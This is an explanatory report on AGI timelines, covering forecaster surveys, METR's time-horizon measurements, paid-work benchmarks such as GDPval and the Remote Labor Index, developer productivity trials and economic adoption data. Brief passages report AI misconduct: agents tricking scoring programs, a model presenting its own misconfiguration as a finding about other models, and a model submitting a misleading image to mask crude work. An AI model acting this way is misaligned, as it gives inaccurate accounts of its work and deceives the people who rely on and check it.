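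The choice of forecasters can produce a gap this large. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, used the Metaculus definition and gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had given a slightly lower chance of AGI by 2048. Some of that difference is due to ChatGPT, which came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's dates had moved a good deal since 2022. But the 18 years between 2030 and 2048 is nearly twice the gap between Metaculus and LEAP at the 25% mark. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus, too, attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

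LEAP's experts and superforecasters have very different backgrounds, yet their dates for the same question were only three years apart. Differences between forecasters therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gap with Metaculus. The demanding definition probably accounts for a fair part of it, and self-selection for much of the rest. Measuring how much each contributes would require LEAP and Metaculus forecasters to answer both questions.

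### Whether to defer to any of these groups

Someone without a view has good reason to care what these groups think. AI researchers understand the technology, and a broad sample of them is less invested in AGI than the staff of the companies trying to build it. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane: if 30% of experts say it will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to get on. The comparison supports preparing for early AGI, but it doesn't help with estimating when AGI will arrive. A policymaker who also has to worry about acting too early would want to know why the 70% disagree.

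The argument against deferring to researchers is that publishing papers about a particular kind of algorithm does little to prepare them to predict where the whole field is heading. They also give inconsistent answers to questions about tasks and occupations. Superforecasters are more careful with probabilities, but they earned their reputation on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so. Nobody has been able to check whether that skill extends to unprecedented events decades away. On recent short-range questions about AI, Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than the experts had. Company leaders did well in the same comparison and can see models before release, but their need to raise money may bias their forecasts.

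The expert date has also moved little over a much longer period, which is a further reason for caution. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from the early 2010s, years before the first LLM. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a date of 2050. LEAP's definition is stricter, so the comparison may understate how much expectations have changed. But the field changed greatly between the two surveys, and a forecast that barely moved in response probably rests on a general sense that AGI is a few decades off.

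Surveys can therefore show how widely informed people disagree and that a date around 2030 is within the normal range of opinion, but not which date is right. 80,000 Hours, which gives some weight to every group, reaches much the same conclusion.

The three camps can each cite different parts of these results. Optimists can point out that both the researchers and the Metaculus users have brought their dates forward by many years since 2020, and that events have often happened sooner than the median answer. Moderates can draw more support from the medians themselves. Alexander's date of 2034 is a year from the Metaculus figure, and Erdil's 2040 lies between Metaculus and LEAP. Sceptics can cite the AAAI result and the 2116 date, but LEAP's answers about social impact may support them better. Just over half of the experts think the most likely outcome by 2040 is something on the scale of electricity,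 which is quite close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

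## Tests of how long a task AI can complete

Many forecasters prefer to start from a measurement instead of other people's opinions. The one they use most is METR's time horizon, usually given as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours, and METR estimated that it was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so the camps disagree about what the trend implies for other work.

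The graph of these results has shaped the debate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the graph is many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR began with 170 tasks, which the critical essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* breaks down by type. Sixty-six are tasks a person can do in a few seconds, such as completing a single word of code. Another 97 take longer and include looking up a fact on Wikipedia and setting up a web server. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take hours, such as turning the old language model GPT-2 into a chatbot.

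To find out how long each task takes, METR pays professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

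METR then runs each model as an agent, six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as tricking the scoring program. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, then

*p*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

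When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*t*₈₀ = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures imply a gentle slope, with a *β* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would still finish an eight-hour task about one time in four, but it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would make the result unreliable.

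The 80% horizon is shorter because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models this as a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, like the risk that a radioactive atom will decay. The 80% horizon should then be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20, close to the 18 this ratio predicts. For GPT-5, the ratio predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above the measured 25.

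GPT-5's results on individual tasks suggest why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks of a given length are therefore much harder for an AI than others, which flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length.

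A time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

### The record since 2019

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They calculated that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and applied to real-world software.

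In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its task set, which grew from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On the new set, the doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days. The different mix of tasks was enough to shorten METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

This set also soon became too easy to measure new models precisely. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

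The next update, on 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They found that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that on coding and optimisation the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

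| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | Measured by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The figures come from different versions of the task set, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall increase is too large for the version changes to explain. The best models went from 55 minutes to 27 hours in about 21 months, which is 4.9 doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have reached only a little over seven hours.

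### Tests of judgment

An AI that automates research would also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and a computer can't check such decisions against an answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

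METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year ago. This is compatible with the finding that none was useful, because a design can be close to acceptable and still not be worth using. The ratings depend on the judgment of METR's staff, and nobody has a way to convert them into hours. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

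Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. The results give his view some support because they show a large gap between writing code and deciding what is worth building, but they are weaker evidence that the gap will last.

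### From 27 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from 27 hours, the time horizon has to grow by a factor of 6.2, and the number of doublings is

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6

Reaching a one-month horizon at 50% success takes about 9 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 18 months if it doubles every seven. Reaching it at 80% success takes about 2.5 more doublings if the 80% horizon stays as far below the 50% horizon as it was for GPT-5.

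| A month-long task, counting from November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | About 9 months (September 2027) | About 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 80% success, with GPT-5's gap | About 18 months (May 2028) | About 36 months (late 2029) |

Asking for 80% success instead of 50% thus delays the date about as much as going back to the old rate of progress.

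The arithmetic assumes that the doubling time stays constant, though it has shortened with each of METR's updates. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a definite date. That comparison predates the fast growth of the past year and a half. METR did not fit a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of slowing and would have had to guess where the ceiling was.

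It also assumes that the starting point is right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human timings. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, that would move the date by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

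The doubling time is much more reliable, because it changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all of METR's human timings are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the growth between models is the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. That would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

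A further assumption is that each doubling represents a similar gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time is a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, but that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. A model's time horizon could therefore double almost four times in that range with only a small improvement in ability. Doublings between 27 and 167 hours could also require little improvement, or each could be harder than the last. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. If so, a straight line on METR's graph shows that the length of tasks models can complete grows at a steady rate, but not that their ability does.

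A month-long task has to be a single piece of work. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of an AI could do them in parallel. It means work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what has already been tried. Much of what people do in a month is a string of shorter jobs and conversations, so the extrapolation doesn't directly apply to it.

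### Objections and METR's replies

The most common complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company and mostly have answers that a program can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically, so companies can train models on very similar problems. Models could then improve much faster on the benchmark than on ordinary work.

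METR accepts most of this. It found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. A two-hour task, in METR's measure, is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and an employee who already knows the project would need less time. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job. But it argues that the trend extends beyond software, because its follow-up work found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons there were longer or shorter.

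Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure how much the tidiness of benchmark tasks matters. He compared benchmark time horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most advanced models in September, he put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data.

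Naam estimated the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, rather than from METR's own measurements, and his estimates look too high. METR's best result in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon were shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, it would be about five hours. This would still be roughly 25 times OpenAI's figure, so better measurements would probably shrink the gap Naam found without closing it. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

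Critics also object that the newest results rest on too few very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that this was a serious problem in early 2026. Many of the human times for the long tasks were also guesses, and she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The November tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, so the problem will return if horizons keep doubling.

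The human times may be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors start without the background a regular employee would have. But METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up might have needed much longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

### What each camp sees in the graph

Optimists care most about how fast the trend is rising. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged the trend's flaws but still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, and they partly base their forecasts on it. They estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, and METR's later estimate was shorter. The benchmark leaves out most jobs other than coding and machine learning, but this matters less to optimists because those are the skills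 AI companies need for their own research.

Sceptics point to the gap between benchmark results and real work. Naam thinks the graph is badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Slower growth is a stronger objection than the size of the gap, because if performance on real work lagged by a constant factor but improved at the same rate, the same abilities would only arrive later. However, the data cover only four months at one company, and employees may assign harder tasks as models improve.

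Moderates can accept METR's trend and still expect a wait, since METR thinks horizons will vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Suppose some kind of office work has a horizon 100 times shorter than software's, or about 16 minutes today. That work would be 6.6 doublings behind software, or two years at the current rate and almost four at the old one. AI would reach month-long tasks of that kind between late 2029 and spring 2032 if progress there is as fast as it has been in software.

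## Tests on paid work and trials of productivity

A computer can score most of METR's tasks, but a client who commissions a floor plan has to judge whether it is good enough. Two benchmarks launched in autumn 2025 imitate this by having people compare an AI's work with what professionals had already produced for the same job. Separate trials measure whether workers finish their own tasks faster when they are allowed to use AI. Benchmark scores have risen very quickly. The trials have found mostly modest speedups, and in one case a slowdown, but they used models that are now out of date.

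### Two benchmarks made from past jobs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The work takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products, spending over an hour on each comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its product beat or tied with the professional's.

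When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%, close to parity with people. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. In a later variant, GDPval-AA, a judge grades the work and models are rated against one another, so the scores don't show how newer models compare with people. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 still led Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on that variant (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

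*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only the voice-over. Another is to make a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a new cut of stone. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. The AI passes only if its version meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it.

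The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The July 2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from Anthropic's comparison, as reported by Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

| Model | Score published | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
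| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score doubled about every three months over this period. It can't keep growing at that rate for long, because one more doubling would bring it to 83%. Small differences in the table mean little, since half a percentage point is about one project.

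Some of the rise also comes from changes to the test. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agents had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first one revised it. The Center for AI Safety made these changes because it wanted to measure what the models could realistically achieve.

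### Why the first scores were so far apart

In autumn 2025, one benchmark suggested that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, and another that it could do almost none of their work. Three differences between the benchmarks seem to help explain the gap, though none accounts for all of it: how fully they specify the task, how long the work takes and what counts as success.

GDPval gives the model all the context in a single request, which experts wrote for the benchmark and reviewers revised several times. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. RLI's briefs also contain enough information to finish the job, but many leave more of the choices to the worker. For the tree-care advertisement, for example, the worker has to script the images, choose a visual style and match the timing to the voice-over.

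RLI's projects are also longer, with a mean of 28.9 hours of human work against GDPval's seven. But length may not explain the difference in results, because the Center for AI Safety found that, unlike in METR's tests, success on RLI projects did not fall as the human working time rose. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes.

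Both benchmarks count a tie with the human as a success, but RLI also requires that a client would accept the work. A GDPval grader only has to say which product is better. These judgments are noisy, as two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, and noise pulls a very low score towards 50%. Suppose a model's work is worse than the human's on nine tasks out of ten, and each grader picks the better product 82% of the time. Two such graders would agree about 70% of the time, and the model would win about 24% of comparisons (0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 18%) rather than 10%. The real effect is probably smaller, because graders make fewer mistakes when one product is plainly bad.

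RLI reports that its evaluators agreed about 94% of the time. But because nearly every project fails, two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time, so the figure is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it appears.

The kind of work probably matters most. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. RLI has a lot of 3D design, architecture, video and audio, where a worker must use specialised software and check the result by eye or ear. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* attributes 45.6% of the early failures to poor quality, 35.7% to incomplete work (such as videos that stopped too soon) and 17.6% to corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. Some projects failed in several ways. The early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are much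 closer to GDPval's tasks.

RLI also leaves out some of the work AI does best. It excludes back-end programming, which builds the parts of an application that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily inspect it on their web platform. So a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of all remote work, and the true share could be higher or lower.

### Code and research judged by an employer's standard

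In software, the person responsible for a project's code, called the maintainer, makes a decision much like the client's. The maintainer reads each proposed change and either merges it or sends it back. A change can pass every automatic test and still be clumsy, badly documented or inconsistent with the rest of the program. FrontierCode 2.0, a deliberately hard benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even in software, AI's strongest field, the best model fell short of this standard on about half of the tasks.

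Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the work on every task would have been "rejected or revised" if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

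Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. The score therefore leaves out some work that AI already does.

### From a benchmark score to time saved

Work that fails half the time can still be worth requesting. Suppose a person would need *T* hours for a task, spends *R* hours instructing the AI and checking its work, and gets something usable with probability *p*. If a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping, the expected time is

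*R* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

Trying the AI first saves time only if its success rate, *p*, is greater than *R*/*T*, where *R* is the time spent on instructions and checking and *T* is the time a person needs to do the project. For RLI's median project of 11.5 hours, with one hour for instructions and checking, the break-even success rate is about 9%. At the launch score of 2.5%, using the AI would have raised the expected time to 12.2 hours. At a score of 41.3%, the expected time falls to about 7.8 hours, a speedup of roughly 1.5x.

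Shorter tasks have a higher break-even success rate. If a programmer needs two hours for a task and half an hour to instruct and check the AI, the AI has to succeed more than a quarter of the time. Checking also takes skill. When the Center for AI Safety let an AI judge RLI projects, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human judges passed. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it, which would have fooled a client who checked only the picture.

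### METR's trials with programmers

METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

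People who know a codebase well have the least to gain from AI help, and checking its output can slow them down. They may also notice the typing they avoided more than the minutes they spent prompting, waiting and correcting. Whatever the cause, the gap between felt and measured speed makes it risky to rely on workers' own estimates of their productivity, including [the speedups that AI companies' staff report].

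The models soon improved. A participant who works on the LessWrong website wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he could believe AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe by the time the results came out.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial. With AI, their tasks took 18% less time, an uplift of 1 / (1 − 0.18), or about 1.22x. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, or about 1.04x. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero effect.

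METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the trial measured, because the trial missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

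Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI. The other two take eight hours each by hand but only two with AI, so the developer doesn't submit them. The trial would then find no time saved, even though AI would cut the total for all ten tasks from 32 hours to 20.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks submitted to the trial | 16 | 16 | 1x |
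| Two tasks held back | 16 | 4 | 4x |
| All ten | 32 | 20 | 1.6x |

The trial measures no benefit, although AI saves this developer 12 hours out of 32. Random assignment doesn't fix the problem, because the developer chose the tasks before METR assigned them.

It is hard to tell how far selection distorted the real trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data with assumptions chosen to lean towards high speedups and found a speedup of about 20%. This figure is exploratory rather than a best guess, but it suggests that selection need not have masked an enormous effect. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, rightly objects to posts that quote the 18% figure as an established productivity boost.

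Time saved can also overstate the benefit. Some developers told METR that they now chose tasks that suited AI. A programmer might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a day by hand, but would not have built it at all without AI. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These are again people's own estimates, and the 2025 trial gives good reason to discount them.

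### Trials in other occupations

Results outside programming have been more positive. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it, and took about 16% less time than individuals without it. However, the exercise was short, and LLMs are well suited to generating ideas.

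*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. A staged introduction allows a comparison similar to random assignment, though a less reliable one. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. This fits METR's first result, since the developers in that study were experts on their own projects. Both studies used much weaker models than those of late 2026.

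### Tasks, jobs and the three camps

Automating most of a job's tasks doesn't automate the job. Suppose somebody works 40 hours a week, and AI lets them do 24 hours of that work four times as fast but can't help with the other 16. The week's work now takes 6 + 16 = 22 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 16 hours would limit the speedup to 2.5x.

The benchmarks contain very little of what goes into those 16 hours. GDPval leaves out communication between people and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, and RLI leaves out projects that require dealing directly with a client. Because of these gaps, Brand and Burnham (2026) say in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions, though they expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. An employee also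 decides what needs doing, finds out who has the missing information and remembers what went wrong last time.

Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis deliberately ignore each sector's contribution to GDP and concentrate on fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% on their test in November 2026, the same month Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on RLI. Neither score is an estimate of the share of the economy that AI could automate.

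Optimists stress how fast the scores are rising. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, treated RLI's July results as a significant improvement, and the best score has more than doubled since. Mowshowitz thinks the latest gain alone shows that Fable 5.2 can do work that AI previously couldn't. The rise in scores is strong evidence against the idea that progress is confined to maths and code, because much of RLI is design and media work.

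Sceptics have often cited RLI's launch score and METR's 19% slowdown. UNU's *Beyond the Hype*, for instance, emphasised that AI agents failed at 97% of the freelance projects. Both results were sound, but they describe 2025 models, and the failure rate on RLI is now 59%. Epoch AI's tests on its own work give sceptics a better argument, because the newer models Hong tested still fall short, and AI does worst on open-ended tasks that need judgment.

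Moderates can point to evidence that AI is improving gradually across many kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues drew on more than 60,000 evaluations of over 6,000 text-based tasks and found little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few of them. Gradual improvement could also produce a jump like RLI's rise from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months, because a project passes only if a client would accept it. If many projects were just below that standard, a modest rise in quality would make a lot of them acceptable at once. The same could happen in offices, where a manager may get little use out of an AI that does 65% of a task properly, then hand over the whole task once the AI can do all of it.

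## Adoption, jobs and output in the economy

If managers were handing whole tasks to AI, the change would eventually show up in employment and output statistics. So far there is little sign of it. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and when the Census Bureau last asked, nearly all businesses said it had not changed how many people they employ. The United States has fewer office jobs than past growth would predict, but nobody has worked out how much of the shortfall is due to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect large effects to take decades, however good the models get. Their critics reply that AI can help businesses adopt it, and that a system able to do a whole job would require little reorganisation.

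### Use by firms and employees

The best figures on firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which represents all US businesses with employees except farms (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data*, 2026). The Bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

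In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share was about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau started asking about AI in *any* business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. A graph that joins the two series therefore shows a jump caused by the new question rather than by faster adoption. On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau has since reworded the question again.

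Surveys of employees find that more people are using AI, but that they don't spend long using it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) gives Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026. The weekly figure is from a separate study by Gallup and two other organisations, covered in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports estimates of working time from a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64.

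| Measure, United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| Businesses with 250 or more employees that use AI | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% |
| All businesses that use AI | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
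| Working hours in which people use generative AI | May 2026 | 6.3% |
| Working hours that generative AI saves | May 2026 | 2.2% |

The last two rows matter most for output, and together they imply that an hour spent with AI saves about 21 minutes. That estimate relies on a survey of workers, who may misjudge the time they save. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Use of AI is growing. An earlier estimate put it at 0.5–3.5% of working hours in August 2024.

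Executives report a similar pattern. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. But employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

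Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users were already more likely to hold good jobs. They would probably be better off than non-users even if AI did nothing for them, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what AI does for people.

### Effects on jobs and pay

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. Tabarrok takes this as good news so far.

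The answers are rough, however. In the first round, 5.4% of businesses reported an effect on employment, but only about 5% said they used AI. Some must have made a mistake or counted a use that the narrower question about AI use left out. A manager who doesn't replace someone who leaves may not count that as an effect of AI. The employment question also misses jobs that a business loses because a competitor with AI has taken its customers.

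The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US say they have found slower hiring of this kind in a November report, which Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers projected the growth in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 forward to the present. On that path the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

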